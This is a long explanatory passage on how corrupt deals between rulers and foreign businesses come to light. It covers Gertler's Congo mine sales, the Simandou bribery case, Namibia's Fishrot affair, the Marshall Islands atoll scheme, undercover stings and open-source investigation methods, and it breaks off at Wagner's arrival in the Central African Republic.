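Dan Gertler, an Israeli diamond trader, arrived in Congo in 1997 at 23 and befriended Joseph Kabila, whose father had just overthrown Mobutu. Kabila became president in 2001. Over the following years, companies linked to Gertler bought stakes in state-owned mines, often from Gécamines, the state mining company, and sold all or part of those stakes to foreign investors at a large profit.

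An early example was KOV, a ruined copper mine. In 2004 Gécamines agreed to give 75 per cent of the project to a company owned by Gertler and Beny Steinmetz, an Israeli businessman. In June 2005 a Congolese commission recommended halting negotiations, but a presidential decree approved the deal that October. The partners floated the business in London in July 2006. Sergeant reports in *Panama Papers unravel DRC mining concession deals* that their shares were then worth more than $1 billion, and that Gertler had initially paid $3 million. The Panama Papers also helped to document Steinmetz's dealings over Guinea's Simandou iron-ore deposit.

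When asked about this, Gertler said through an agent that the investment the partners had promised was what mattered. He had a point. Comparing $3 million with $1 billion exaggerates how cheaply Congo sold, because the mine needed $600 million to $700 million of work and some of the company's stock market value was cash from its new shareholders. But Congo held no open tender, so nobody knows what another investor would have offered.

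The sale of SMKK, a copper and cobalt mine, gives a cleaner comparison, because the same half of the mine was sold twice within months. *Out of Africa* (2016), a report by Global Witness, a campaign group that investigates corruption, reconstructs the sales. The final buyer was ENRC, a mining company then listed in London. It already owned the other half and had the right to buy the state's half before anyone else could.

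In December 2009 ENRC paid $25 million for an option to buy that half from Emerald Star, a Gertler-linked company in the British Virgin Islands that did not yet own it. In February 2010 Gécamines sold the stake to Emerald Star for $15 million, and in June ENRC paid another $50 million to complete its purchase. Emerald Star had received $75 million for a stake that cost it $15 million. ENRC could have used its own right to buy the stake without involving Emerald Star.

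A larger deal involved Kolwezi, a project to extract copper from old mining waste. In January 2010 Gécamines cancelled its contract with First Quantum, a Canadian company, and secretly awarded 70 per cent of the project to four British Virgin Islands companies associated with Gertler. The companies paid $60 million, which ENRC had lent them. That August, ENRC bought just over half of their parent company for $175 million. It later paid First Quantum $1.25 billion to settle the dispute, then bought the rest of the parent company for $550 million in December 2012.

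Global Witness suspects that Gertler knew in advance that Kolwezi would become available, because two of the four companies were created on 4 September 2009, four months before the cancellation. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because First Quantum had said on 28 August that it knew the government was taking steps to seize the project, so Gertler could have seen an opportunity by then without an inside source. ENRC's loan is harder to explain innocently, because a listed company financed a buyer with no track record of running such a mine, and the buyer then acquired the mine without a public sale.

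The Africa Progress Panel, a group chaired by the former UN secretary-general Kofi Annan, estimated in 2013 that Congo had lost $1.36 billion on five such deals between 2010 and 2012. The panel compared the sale prices with commercial valuations, which can vary widely for mining assets. Gertler denied through a spokesman that he had bought assets below their value. ENRC and Glencore, the Swiss commodities company that bought other mining stakes linked to him, also denied wrongdoing.

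### What was known before the leak

Most of this was public well before April 2016. Global Witness, journalists and a British member of parliament, Eric Joyce, had pieced it together from leaked contracts, details in company documents, and patterns in how the offshore companies were registered. Some of the prices came from reports to shareholders by final buyers that were listed in London.

| Date | Development |
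|---|---|
| January to June 2010 | Gertler-linked companies acquire Kolwezi and the SMKK stake, and resell SMKK |
| November 2011 | Eric Joyce publishes documents on the mine sales |
| June 2012 | Global Witness reports on the ownership of Congolese oil blocks |
| April 2013 | Britain's Serious Fraud Office opens a criminal investigation into ENRC |
| April 2016 | The Panama Papers appear |
| September 2016 | Och-Ziff settles a US bribery case |
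| November 2017 | The Paradise Papers appear |
| December 2017 | The United States imposes sanctions on Gertler |

The 2010 sales were thus exposed after about two years, and the Panama Papers did not shorten that delay. Some consequences also came before the leak. In 2012 the International Monetary Fund stopped a loan programme, with about $225 million not yet paid out, after Congo failed to publish full details of another Gécamines sale to a British Virgin Islands company. The African Development Bank then withheld a planned $87 million.

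Gertler's name appeared in more than 200 Mossack Fonseca documents. The most specific new detail Global Witness takes from them is that in 2010 the law firm set up two of his companies, which obtained oil blocks in eastern Congo in disputed circumstances. Its work for them ended soon after it set them up. The leak gave reporters another source on his offshore companies, but it did not establish what, if anything, Kabila received for the mines.

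Reuters and Bloomberg had already reported that one sale involving Gertler led the state mining company to contribute $10 million to an election fund before the 2011 vote. When Global Witness asked Gertler whether he or his companies had contributed to Kabila's campaigns, he replied without answering. He has denied making large contributions to Kabila's 2006 campaign.

Much stronger evidence of payments came from American investigators, who could demand emails and bank records. On 29 September 2016, the New York hedge fund Och-Ziff agreed to pay about $412 million to settle bribery charges, and one of its subsidiaries pleaded guilty. The fund had helped finance an Israeli businessman in Congo. Prosecutors said he and others had paid officials more than $100 million in bribes for access to mines at favourable prices. The court papers did not name him, but news organisations identified him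 as Gertler. Och-Ziff had attracted the authorities' attention in 2011, so the inquiry did not begin with the Panama Papers.

Gertler denied the allegations. The prosecutors did not charge him, and Och-Ziff had agreed to their statement of facts in its own settlement, so he never had a trial at which to contest the allegations. The evidence behind the statement was probably better than anything in the Panama Papers, but the public saw only selected passages of it.

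A second leak, the Paradise Papers, was published in November 2017 and came largely from Appleby, an offshore law firm that had worked for Glencore. Global Witness had already shown that Glencore made secret loans to companies linked to Gertler. The new files included the terms of a $45 million loan made in 2009, when Glencore wanted Gertler to help secure an agreement with the Congolese authorities over another mining company. Glencore could demand the money back if the agreement did not come through. Glencore said that the loan was on commercial terms. Journalists could not have found this contract in Mossack Fonseca's files.

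In December 2017 the US Treasury sanctioned Gertler over what it called "opaque and corrupt mining and oil deals". American companies could no longer deal with him, and he lost access to dollars. A foreign company could still pay him in another currency if it found a willing bank, though it risked sanctions itself, according to The Irish Times' *Glencore to restart royalty payments to sanctioned billionaire*. Glencore owed him royalties on production from its Congolese mines and chose to resume paying them.

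In January 2021, days before Donald Trump's first term ended, the US Treasury issued a licence that effectively suspended the sanctions on Gertler, according to Mining Journal's *Trump lifts Gertler's US ban in 11th hour reprieve*. The Biden administration withdrew the licence two months later. In 2022 Gertler agreed in a settlement with Congo to return mining and oil assets, but he kept royalties from several mines. That year Glencore pleaded guilty in the United States to bribing officials in several countries, including Congo. The Serious Fraud Office closed its ENRC investigation in 2023 without bringing charges, saying it did not have enough admissible evidence.

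In June 2026, Gertler was still under US sanctions and still receiving royalties tied to two Glencore mines, according to a Human Rights Watch commentary republished as allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). In February, Glencore had signed a non-binding memorandum to sell 40 per cent of its interests in two Congolese mines to the Orion consortium, according to Glencore and Orion CMC's *Proposed acquisition by US-backed Orion Critical Mineral Consortium of a strategic stake* (2026). The consortium includes a US government finance agency, and Human Rights Watch feared that Washington might ease the sanctions to help the purchase.

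MiningMX's *US-backed group nears completion of Glencore Congo mine deal* (2026), published in October, reported that the buyer's side described the purchase as in its final stages. *Glencore aims for March milestone in $9bn DRC copper deal* (Peyper, 2026) reported that it had not closed by 7 December, when Glencore hoped to finish by the end of March 2027. The US government is therefore punishing Gertler while trying to invest in mines that pay him.

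### Payments from inside a bank

Files from a law firm such as Mossack Fonseca can show who owns a company, but they often contain little about the money that passes through it. Bank files can show the transfers, with dates and amounts. Congo Hold-up, an investigation published in November 2021, used 3.5 million documents from BGFIBank, a Gabonese banking group with a branch in Congo. PPLAAF, an organisation that protects African whistleblowers, and the French news site Mediapart obtained the files and shared them with 19 media outlets and five non-governmental organisations.

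President Kabila's adopted brother, Francis Selemani, ran BGFIBank's Congolese branch, and one of Kabila's sisters held 40 per cent of its shares. The investigation found that at least $138 million in public money passed through the bank to Kabila's family and associates between 2013 and 2018. The payers included the central bank, Gécamines and the electoral commission. Much of the money went through Sud Oil, a shell company controlled by members of Kabila's circle.

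The records also linked Kabila's circle to foreign investors. Congo had agreed to let Chinese state companies mine copper and cobalt in return for roads and other public works. Reporters found that a little-known company, Congo Construction Company, had received money from the Chinese side of the project and passed tens of millions of dollars to people and businesses around Kabila. Company papers alone might have identified the firm's owner and directors without linking it to the president.

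Kabila's side rejected the accusations. Bank records are strong evidence that a transfer took place, but weaker evidence of why. A payment described as a loan may be a real loan, and any favour it bought may never have been put in writing. Large sums also left the bank as cash. Investigators could see who withdrew it but had to find out by other means who ended up with it.

Some of these payments had started eight years before publication. A bank employee, Jean-Jacques Lumumba, gave journalists documents about the branch in 2016, so part of the story was known while Kabila was still in office. The full set of documents came out almost three years after he stepped down. Congo's justice ministry called for an inquiry within days, but by then the recipients had had years to move the money.

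### What a trove leaves out

Each leak covers the clients of a particular firm or bank. The Panama Papers would not have exposed someone who never used Mossack Fonseca, or a ruler paid in diamonds, as Eyadema was. Deals that pass through offshore lawyers and international banks leave more copies of their paperwork, so they are probably overrepresented among the exposed cases.

A source's decision to copy an archive also has little to do with when any particular deal began. The Mossack Fonseca files ran from 1977 to the end of 2015. If two clients had made the same arrangement, one in 1986 and the other in 2014, the leak would have exposed the first after thirty years and the second after two. Neither figure would be a good forecast of how long the next deal will stay secret. An arrangement made after the copying stopped would not appear at all, and clients who learn that a firm has leaked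 can move to another.

Reporters can test whether the documents they receive are authentic, but they may be unable to tell what the source left out. A disgruntled employee might copy only one department's records. A foreign intelligence service might leak an enemy's secrets and withhold a friend's. Readers would then get a distorted picture of who makes secret deals, even if every document were genuine.

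### Fewer reporters, more files

Leaked records are of little use without journalists to read them, and the United States had been funding many of those journalists. USAID, the agency that distributed much of American foreign aid, supported 6,200 journalists and 707 news outlets in 2023. Reporters Without Borders found that Congress had allocated about $268 million to independent media and the free flow of information for 2025. In January of that year President Trump froze most foreign aid, and his administration went on to dismantle USAID. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative newsrooms that had worked on the Panama Papers, laid off about a fifth of its staff.

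In December 2024, before the cuts, Mediapart and several partners reported that the US government had been OCCRP's largest donor and had a say in senior appointments. OCCRP replied that donors had no influence over its stories. The grants then ended so suddenly that newsrooms had no time to find other funding. The loss probably matters most in poor countries, where local advertising and subscriptions can seldom pay for months of work on a single story. Reporters there are also the most likely to recognise a president's relatives in a list of shareholders.

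In December 2025 ICIJ and the German broadcaster NDR published the Damascus Dossier, based on more than 134,000 files from the security services of Syria's former ruler, Bashar al-Assad. On 14 September 2026 ICIJ and partners in 24 countries began publishing China Capital, an investigation based on 4.8 million records from the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), the world's largest bank by assets. The records concern the bank's London operations. *About the China Capital investigation* (Starkman, 2026) describes them as "only a glimpse" of the bank's business.

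*Frequently asked questions about the China Capital investigation* (Alecci, 2026) lists Angola's state oil company and a bank owned by the daughters of Azerbaijan's president among ICBC's clients, though being a bank's client is not evidence of a secret deal. The Angolan records date from the rule of José Eduardo dos Santos, who left office in 2017, so at least part of Angola's relationship with ICBC was about nine years old when the public learned of it.

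Bank files are useful partly because a borrower may have to tell its lender things it would rather not tell the public. Gunvor, an energy trading company, said in 2023 that it had largely wound down its trade in Russian oil. *Gunvor publicly condemned Russia's war but continued to do business* (Alecci, 2026) reports that, in letters to the bank ICBC, the company acknowledged continuing business with Russian producers and maintained that this complied with sanctions law. Outsiders could compare the two accounts only after someone copied the bank's correspondence.

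## Insiders, rivals and secret recordings

Bank files rarely show what a payment bought, and the people who know seldom volunteer it. Most of them profited from the deal and could go to prison for it, so they tend to talk only when their own circumstances change.

### Why people who took part talk

A minister who keeps a president's secret can expect protection only while the president is in power. UNITA's officers described Savimbi's bargains only after they had defected or been captured. An insider who fears prosecution may also offer testimony in the hope of better treatment.

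Disputes over money are another common cause of exposure. Nobody can ask a court to enforce a bribe, so a partner who doesn't get his share can do little except threaten to reveal the deal. This helps explain why people keep papers that could convict them, since a signed contract may be their only leverage over the other side.

Some insiders act from conscience. They have often already left the organisation, sometimes after a quarrel, so the accused can dismiss them as bitter former employees. Rivals, such as a company that lost the mine or a politician who wants the president's job, usually know less about the deal but will spend money and effort to learn more.

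These motives are a reason to doubt what someone says about a private conversation. They matter less for a document, because experts can test a signature no matter who supplied it. In the Simandou case in Guinea, investigators had a witness, her signed contracts and a recording of a man trying to get the contracts destroyed.

### The president's wife and the iron mountains

Simandou is a 110-kilometre range in south-eastern Guinea with some of the richest iron ore in the world. Rio Tinto, an Anglo-Australian mining company, had held rights there since 1997. BSG Resources (BSGR), the mining company of Beny Steinmetz's group, wanted a share. It learned of the opportunity from three businessmen who traded in West Africa and had no mining experience: Frédéric Cilins, Michael Noy and Avraham Lev Ran.

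The fullest account of what followed is *BSG Resources Limited v. Republic of Guinea* (2022), a decision by three arbitrators at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states. Cilins reached Guinea's president, Lansana Conté, through Conté's fourth wife, Mamadie Touré. She attended a meeting in December 2005 at which Conté lent BSGR his helicopter to look at the mountains. The helicopter landed in Rio Tinto's area. Two months later BSGR had permits to explore north and south of that area.

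On 13 February 2006 the three businessmen paid $1,500 for Pentler, a shell company in the British Virgin Islands. The next day BSGR promised Pentler 17.65 per cent of its Guinean business and $19.5 million in success fees. Within a week Pentler had promised $15 million of the fees to local partners, including Touré's half-brother, and a stake worth 5 per cent of the project to Touré herself.

In February 2008 BSGR's manager in Guinea, Asher Avidan, also signed two contracts directly with her about Blocks 1 and 2, the northern half of Rio Tinto's concession. If she helped BSGR get the blocks, it would give her 5 per cent of them and pay $4 million, half for her and half for her to distribute to other people.

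In July 2008 the mines minister turned down BSGR's application because Rio Tinto held the land. Later that month the government withdrew Rio Tinto's concession, and in August the minister lost his post. On 9 December his successor took Blocks 1 and 2 from Rio Tinto and gave them to BSGR. Conté died that month. In April 2010 BSGR agreed to sell 51 per cent of its Guinean business to Vale, a Brazilian mining company, for $2.5 billion, of which Vale paid $500 million at once.

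Part of this was visible from the start. In September 2006 *L'Aurore*, a Guinean newspaper, reported that the president's fourth wife had presided at the opening of BSGR's office and that her brother worked there. A video of the reception shows presidential guards around her. Anyone in the capital, Conakry, could have worked out that BSGR had an ally close to the president, but the payments were much better hidden. In August 2009, for example, BSGR paid a businessman, Ghassan Boutros, $1.3 million and recorded it as consulting fees, although his invoice was for two Caterpillar machines and a generator. About two weeks later he sent $998,000 to Touré, who had also invoiced him for Caterpillar machines. The arbitrators found no sign that anyone had delivered any machines.

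### An unpaid partner and a new president

Aboubacar Bah, one of the local partners whom Pentler had promised money in 2006, was the first insider to threaten the deal. In November 2009 he demanded $15.2 million and said he would take BSGR to court. BSGR replied that it had no connection with him and called the demand extortion. But on 31 December it wrote to Pentler to express concern that the matter was still unresolved. Noy answered that Pentler would take care of it, as it had promised Steinmetz.

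In May 2010 Bah turned down $1 million, apparently offered by Cilins. There is no evidence that he ever got more, or that he sued. His letters later helped convince the ICSID tribunal that a BSGR executive had known about Pentler's contracts, but the public learned nothing from them at the time. An unpaid partner has a reason to keep the secret for as long as he still hopes to be paid.

The change of government did more to expose the deal. Alpha Condé won the presidential election in November 2010, and in 2012 set up a commission to review the country's mining contracts. That October the commission wrote to BSGR accusing it of bribery. By then investigators had heard of Touré's contracts. According to a confidential report that Cilins later read aloud to her, Samuel Mebiame had told them that she had given him photocopies. Mebiame was a fixer for rival mining investors, and he later pleaded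 guilty in the United States to conspiring to bribe African officials, including some in Guinea.

Global Witness, the campaign group that investigated Gertler's mine purchases in Congo, also pursued the case. TimesLIVE credits it with a significant role in exposing the deal and cites its finding that Pentler had paid $2.4 million to Touré's company, Matinda. Steinmetz sued the group over its reports.

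BSGR maintained that Condé was the corrupt one and that the review had singled the company out. It had some grounds to complain. Even by Guinea's account, Condé had offered in February 2011 to approve the sale to Vale in return for half the price. In April 2013 Guinea jailed two BSGR employees for seven months, and a West African regional court later ordered the country to compensate them for arbitrary detention. This conduct was a reason to distrust the government's commission, but it did not affect whether Touré's contracts were genuine.

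### Four meetings at an airport

By 2013 Touré was living in Florida, where the FBI investigated her and she agreed to cooperate. In March and April agents recorded her phone calls with Cilins and four meetings between them at Jacksonville airport. At the first meeting he offered to pay her $300,000 immediately and more later if she let him destroy the contracts.

On 11 April she told Cilins that FBI agents had approached her about bribes for Guinean mining rights. He replied that she must destroy the papers and that it was "urgent, urgent, urgent". He now offered her $1 million, with $200,000 in advance and the rest when Condé was no longer president. She would get another $5 million if BSGR kept its rights. He also had her sign a statement saying she had never taken money from BSGR. When she brought him photocopies, he was annoyed because he wanted the originals. Agents arrested him at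 their last meeting, on 14 April. He pleaded guilty to obstructing a criminal investigation and served two years in prison.

The recordings prove that Cilins tried to destroy evidence. They are weaker evidence about Steinmetz, who wasn't there. When Touré asked on the telephone whether "Beny" wanted Cilins to meet her, Cilins said "of course", as one might expect in answer to a leading question. A later exchange is stronger evidence. When Cilins said that "number 1" had approved the payments, Touré asked if he meant Michael Noy. He said no, and whispered "Beny".

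Steinmetz said that Cilins was boasting and had no authority to act for him. That is plausible, because people who sell access do exaggerate their connections. But Steinmetz admitted knowing beforehand that Cilins was going to get a declaration from Touré. On 5 April, six days before she signed it, someone at BSGR had emailed Steinmetz a draft. The tribunal found it "simply not credible" that Cilins had offered her $1 million on his own initiative.

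The operation also preserved the original contracts. BSGR had long called them forgeries, and photocopies would have been hard to defend against that charge. Two forensic experts appointed by the tribunal examined the originals, and the tribunal concluded that they were genuine. It never heard from Touré herself, as both sides objected when it suggested calling her.

### Which evidence proved which fact

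| Fact | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Touré was Conté's wife and could influence him | Her diplomatic passport and the testimony of former ministers |
| BSGR agreed to pay her for help with Blocks 1 and 2 | The two contracts of February 2008 |
| She received the money | Bank transfers and cheques for $5.2 million; other papers bring the total to at least $9.4 million |
| Her influence helped BSGR get the rights | The testimony of former ministers |
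| Pentler acted for BSGR | Matching sums in the 2006 contracts, and an early draft of one of them on a BSGR executive's laptop |
| Cilins tried to destroy the contracts | The FBI recordings |
| Steinmetz knew about Touré and the plan to silence her, which he denies | Emails sent to him, and what Cilins said on the recordings |

The former ministers could describe Conté's instructions to them, which none of the papers recorded. But two of them had signed permits for BSGR, so they had a reason to blame pressure from the palace. Their evidence is stronger because BSGR's own emails described Touré, whom the company called "the Lady", as one of the key people in the country.

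The Panama Papers added to the evidence on Pentler. Before the three businessmen bought it, Pentler had belonged to Onyx, a firm that administered Steinmetz's companies. BSGR described Onyx as wholly independent, but in a 2014 email the compliance department of Mossack Fonseca, which had worked with both, wrote that Onyx and BSG "are the same." BuzzFeed News' *The Panama Papers May Help Unravel The Corruption “Deal Of The Century”* quotes a Global Witness researcher who thought the email strengthened the case against BSGR. BSG denied any wrongdoing.

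The email gave only the opinion of a law firm that had struggled to find out who ultimately owned Pentler, and it came out two years after Guinea had cancelled BSGR's rights. The leak therefore strengthened a case already built on Touré's contracts and the FBI recordings. The tribunal later accepted that BSGR might never have owned Pentler, but found that BSGR had used it to pay intermediaries and hide its own role.

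### The rulings on Simandou

BSGR had taken Guinea to arbitration over the cancelled rights. In May 2022 the tribunal rejected BSGR's claims because the company had obtained all of the disputed rights through corruption. IISD's *The ICSID Tribunal’s decision in BSG Resources v. Guinea* (2024) explains that the arbitrators required reasonable certainty, a lower standard than a criminal court's, and accepted accumulated warning signs as proof.

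Swiss criminal courts also found bribery. In January 2021 a Geneva court sentenced Steinmetz to five years in prison and ordered him to pay 50 million Swiss francs. His lawyers argued that he had met Touré only once and never told anyone to pay her, but the judge said Steinmetz "had his hand on the payments", according to Engineering News' *Mining tycoon Steinmetz sentenced to 5 years in jail in bribery case*.

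In 2023 an appeal court cut the sentence to three years, half of it suspended, and overturned a forgery conviction, according to OCCRP's *Switzerland*. Cilins and Sandra Merloni-Horemans, who administered many of Steinmetz's companies, received suspended sentences. Switzerland's highest court upheld the bribery convictions in March 2025 but sent the question of the 50 million francs back to Geneva for reconsideration. Steinmetz says he is innocent and plans to go to the European Court of Human Rights, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Federal Court upholds Beny Steinmetz’s bribery conviction*.

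Guinea recovered no assets through the Geneva case, according to Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught*. Guinea had fought for years to take part as a victim, but withdrew in 2019 after settling with Steinmetz. Its claim for damages at ICSID also failed, because its own president and a minister had been party to the corruption.

### Fishing quotas in Namibia

In Namibia, the insider came from the company that wanted the favour. Jóhannes Stefánsson ran the Namibian business of Samherji, Iceland's largest fishing company, until 2016. On 12 November 2019, WikiLeaks published about 30,000 documents he had taken when he left, and Icelandic journalists published their findings the same day. Stefánsson said he had paid bribes himself on Samherji's behalf.

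Samherji wanted to catch horse mackerel in Namibian waters, which requires a quota. The fisheries minister, Bernhard Esau, controlled the quotas. The documents pointed to payments from about 2012 to associates of Esau and the justice minister, Sacky Shanghala. One of them was James Hatuikulipi, chairman of the state fishing company, Fishcor. The Institute for Security Studies' *Namibia’s Fishrot trial will test the scales of justice* puts the alleged bribes at about $10 million.

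Samherji denied bribery and blamed Stefánsson, whom it said it had dismissed for misconduct. In 2021 it apologised for poor oversight of its Namibian business. Investigators could compare Stefánsson's emails and payment records with the banks' files. If he had offered only his word, the case might have depended on whether people believed him or the company.

Al Jazeera reporters had meanwhile gone to Namibia posing as Chinese investors who wanted fishing rights. The channel's film, broadcast on 1 December 2019, shows Esau discussing a $200,000 donation to the ruling party. Both ministers had already resigned the day after the documents appeared, and police had arrested them before the end of November.

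The trial has moved far more slowly. One judge withdrew over a possible conflict of interest and another after the defence objected to him, according to Namibian Sun's *Gustavo appears to grow weary of prison, fights for trial to start*. The accused did not finish entering their pleas until December 2024. The trial did not start in August 2025 as planned because the defence tried to have every earlier ruling set aside, as Global Anticorruption Blog's *Justice for Fishrot Victims Once More Delayed* (2025) reports.

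In January 2026 Judge Marelize du Plessis set a new date of 9 March for the trial on 42 charges, according to Mukube's *Fishrot trial starts in March*. She complained of "a tactical delaying strategy" by Shanghala, Hatuikulipi and a third defendant, The Namibian reports. The trial had still not begun on 13 April, when Esau's lawyer asked the court to start despite a pending attempt to remove Du Plessis and told her that his client was already 68, according to NAMPA's *Esau pleads for Fishrot trial to begin* (2026). More than six years after the arrests, no court had decided whether the ministers took bribes.

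### A state within a state in the Pacific

The arrangement in the Marshall Islands differed from the others because the favour was public. In 2017 Cary Yan and Gina Zhou, a Chinese pair who had become Marshallese citizens, proposed a semi-autonomous zone on Rongelap, an atoll contaminated by American nuclear tests. They planned artificial islands with resorts, according to OCCRP's *Chinese ‘Miracle Water’ Grifters Infiltrated the UN and Bribed Politicians*. A draft law would have given the zone its own courts and immigration rules, Islands Business (2023) reports. Yan and Zhou launched the plan in Hong Kong in April 2018 and paid for Marshallese officials to attend. They were also secretly bribing members of parliament to support it.

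President Hilda Heine opposed the zone, which conflicted with the country's constitution. In November 2018 her opponents called a vote of no confidence. Heine said publicly that foreign interests behind the Rongelap plan were trying to turn the atoll into a country within the country. She survived the vote, which split 16 to 16.

Voters learned from the fight in parliament who wanted the zone and why it was dangerous, almost four years before American prosecutors made their case public. The fight also kept the bill from becoming law while Heine was president. But Heine was trying to keep her job and published no proof of bribery, so she had not yet exposed the arrangement.

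Heine lost the presidency in January 2020, and the new parliament passed a resolution endorsing the zone with the support of legislators who had allegedly taken bribes, according to Pacific Island Times' *Bribery scandal rocks Marshall Islands*. American prosecutors had jurisdiction because Yan and Zhou ran their scheme through an organisation in New York. They filed an indictment on 10 August 2020, but the court kept it sealed until 2 September 2022, according to OffshoreAlert's *USA v. Cary Yan et al* (2020). Thai police arrested the pair in November 2020, and the court unsealed the indictment when they reached New York.

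It described approaches to six unnamed officials. Five allegedly took bribes and one refused, according to RNZ's *US extradites naturalised Marshallese citizens in alleged bribery scheme*. The payments totaled only tens of thousands of dollars, for a law that would have handed over much of an atoll's government. Yan and Zhou pleaded guilty to conspiracy. Yan received three and a half years in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Head of Non-Governmental Organization Sentenced for Bribing Officials*, and the United States deported Zhou soon after her sentencing.

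Heine, by then an ordinary member of parliament, demanded the names of those who had taken money. IFC Review's *Marshall Islands ex-president demands inquiry into mini-state plot* quotes her as saying, "The people deserve to know who accepted bribes." Because the defendants pleaded guilty, prosecutors never had to present their full evidence at a trial, where the names might have come out. Voters returned Heine to parliament in 2023, and she became president again in January 2024.

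### How undercover recordings work

Al Jazeera's reporters in Namibia used a method that campaign groups also use. The team invents a buyer that an official would want to meet, such as an investment firm, and gives it a website, business cards and a plausible reason to be in the country. Someone posing as the buyer's representative arranges a meeting, often through a local fixer, and wears a hidden camera. The representative describes what the buyer wants and lets the official explain how to get it.

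In 2013 Global Witness sent an investigator posing as a foreign investor to Sarawak, a Malaysian state on Borneo. Relatives of its chief minister, Taib Mahmud, offered him land, and lawyers explained how to get round the rules on foreign ownership and tax. Taib denied corruption and suggested that the people on film might have been promoting themselves as his agents. Steinmetz made much the same argument about Cilins. A recording proves what the speaker said, but if the speaker describes what an absent person has agreed to, investigators need other evidence that it is true.

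Another weakness of a staged meeting is that the investor is imaginary, so the film can show that an official was willing to sell a favour but not that he ever sold one. Esau's conversation with the false investors does not prove that he took Samherji's money. The FBI's recordings of Cilins are stronger evidence because Touré was a real party to the deal and the two discussed real contracts.

The usual objection to a sting is entrapment, that the investigators tempted someone into a wrong he would not otherwise have committed. In American criminal law, entrapment is a defence only if government agents induced the crime, and it fails if the defendant was already disposed to commit it. That rule doesn't apply to journalists, but their stings may still be unfair, since a large enough offer might corrupt someone who had always been honest.

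Responsible investigators try to answer the objection before they start. Britain's broadcasting code normally permits secret filming only if journalists already have some evidence of a story in the public interest, have reason to expect more evidence, and need the film to make the story credible. It also helps if the official is the first to mention money. The FBI plainly did not give Cilins the idea of destroying the contracts, because he had discussed it with Touré before the recorded meetings.

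Outsiders find it harder to judge whether editing has made a recording misleading. In May 2019 two German publications released a few minutes of a secret film about seven hours long. It showed Heinz-Christian Strache, who had since become Austria's vice-chancellor, offering public contracts to a woman posing as the niece of a Russian oligarch. Strache resigned the next day, but pointed out that he had repeatedly insisted on staying within the law. The publications had reported his insistence, though viewers of a short clip could easily have missed it.

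The best answer to a complaint about editing is to keep the whole recording and let a court or an independent expert see it. The ICSID tribunal had the audio, video and a transcript of Cilins's conversations, which make it possible to tell the name he offered unprompted from his reply to a leading question. Journalists can't always share uncut film, because it may identify a fixer or an informant. Some places, including Florida, also forbid recording a conversation without everyone's consent. Florida makes an exception for police investigations, but a reporter who copied the FBI's methods there could have been committing a crime.

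### How many people had to know

| Arrangement | Start | Evidence of payments published | Exposure delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSGR and Touré | February 2006 | April 2013 | About seven years |
| Samherji and Namibian officials (alleged) | About 2012 | November 2019 | About seven years |
| Yan, Zhou and Marshallese legislators | 2016 | September 2022 | About six years |

In all three cases the outside actor needed something that no one person could secretly provide. BSGR needed permits from a mines ministry, and getting them involved the president's wife, her half-brother, several ministers and a chain of paid intermediaries. Yan and Zhou needed a majority in a 33-member parliament. Each additional person might later feel cheated or frightened, and some will refuse at the outset, as one Marshallese official reportedly did. Someone who refuses a bribe makes an especially good witness because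 they have nothing to confess. Dozens of people must have known part of each secret, yet each lasted at least six years.

A change of power helped expose a deal most clearly in Guinea. Conté's ministers had strong reason to obey him while he was alive, but under Condé they could testify against his family without risk. In the Marshall Islands a struggle for power exposed the zone, but the change of government in 2020 helped the zone's supporters. The same party governed Namibia throughout, and the change that mattered there was Stefánsson's departure from Samherji.

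New governments are also much more willing to investigate their predecessors than themselves. In 2011, while Condé was preparing to review Guinea's mining contracts, Rio Tinto was trying to keep its remaining half of Simandou and paid $10.5 million to a French banker with close ties to the new leadership. Condé's commission did not expose the payment, which became public through leaked emails in 2016. In 2023, Rio Tinto paid $15 million to settle American civil charges over the payment, without admitting or denying them.

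## Flights, satellite images and company registers

Investigators without an insider or leaked files can still find out which planes land at an airfield and how fast a building site grows. Open-source investigation uses material anyone can obtain, such as satellite images, flight data, trade records and company registers. Some of it costs money, but none of it requires the ruler's cooperation, and investigators can begin while a deal is still running.

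### The methods and their usual errors

Most large aircraft carry a transponder, a device that broadcasts the aircraft's identification code, position, height and speed. Hobbyists pick up these signals with cheap receivers and share them with tracking websites. A receiver can detect a plane at cruising height from about 400 kilometres away, but a low-flying plane only from much closer. The Sahara has few receivers. A plane may disappear from the map because no receiver was in range, or because the crew switched the transponder off. People who follow these websites often wrongly treat every gap as an attempt to hide. Even a complete track doesn't show what the plane was carrying.

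Commercial satellites can fill some of the gaps. The company Planet photographs most of the Earth's land almost every day at roughly three metres per pixel. At that resolution, an Ilyushin Il-76, a Soviet-designed cargo plane about 47 metres long, is some fifteen pixels long, enough to recognise it by its shape. A lorry is three or four pixels long, so it is hard to tell from a shed. Sharper images can show vehicles and stacks of crates, but satellites take them less often.

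An image also records only one moment. If planes landed at random times and stayed for four hours, one clear image a day would catch about a sixth of them. If they came and left at night, a daytime image would catch none. The usual error is to treat an empty runway as proof that nothing landed, but analysts can also count too many flights if the same plane stays parked for two days.

Investigators geolocate a photograph or video by matching what it shows, such as a minaret or a line of hills, with satellite images of a known place. Shadows can help date it. If a two-metre post casts a two-metre shadow, the sun was 45 degrees above the horizon, which happens at a given spot only at certain hours on certain dates. Mistakes are more often about time than place, because people repost old videos as new.

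Customs records list what a company shipped, to whom and at what declared value, but the description may be false. One company brought mining machinery into Liberia as farm equipment, which would have looked harmless in any trade database. Investigators can compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports, but the figures can differ even when no one has lied, because import values often include freight and insurance and goods may pass through a third country.

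Company registers list a firm's directors, its formation date and sometimes its shareholders. Registrars have usually accepted companies' filings without checking them, so an investigator who relies on the name on the form may miss the real owner.

### Wagner in the Central African Republic

Faustin-Archange Touadéra, the president of the Central African Republic, controlled little territory beyond his capital when he met Russia's foreign minister in October 2017. That December the Security Council's sanctions committee allowed Russia to send weapons and instructors despite an arms embargo. The instructors began arriving in January 2018. In March Russia's foreign ministry said they were five soldiers and 170 civilians. By the spring journalists were reporting that the civilians came from Wagner, a mercenary group.

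Wagner's presence became public within months, partly because the two governments hid only some of it. Russia described the men as trainers, and Touadéra appeared in public with Russian bodyguards. Neither government disclosed who employed the men or what the country was giving in return. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a Russian businessman close to President Putin, denied any connection with Wagner until September 2022, when he said he had founded it.

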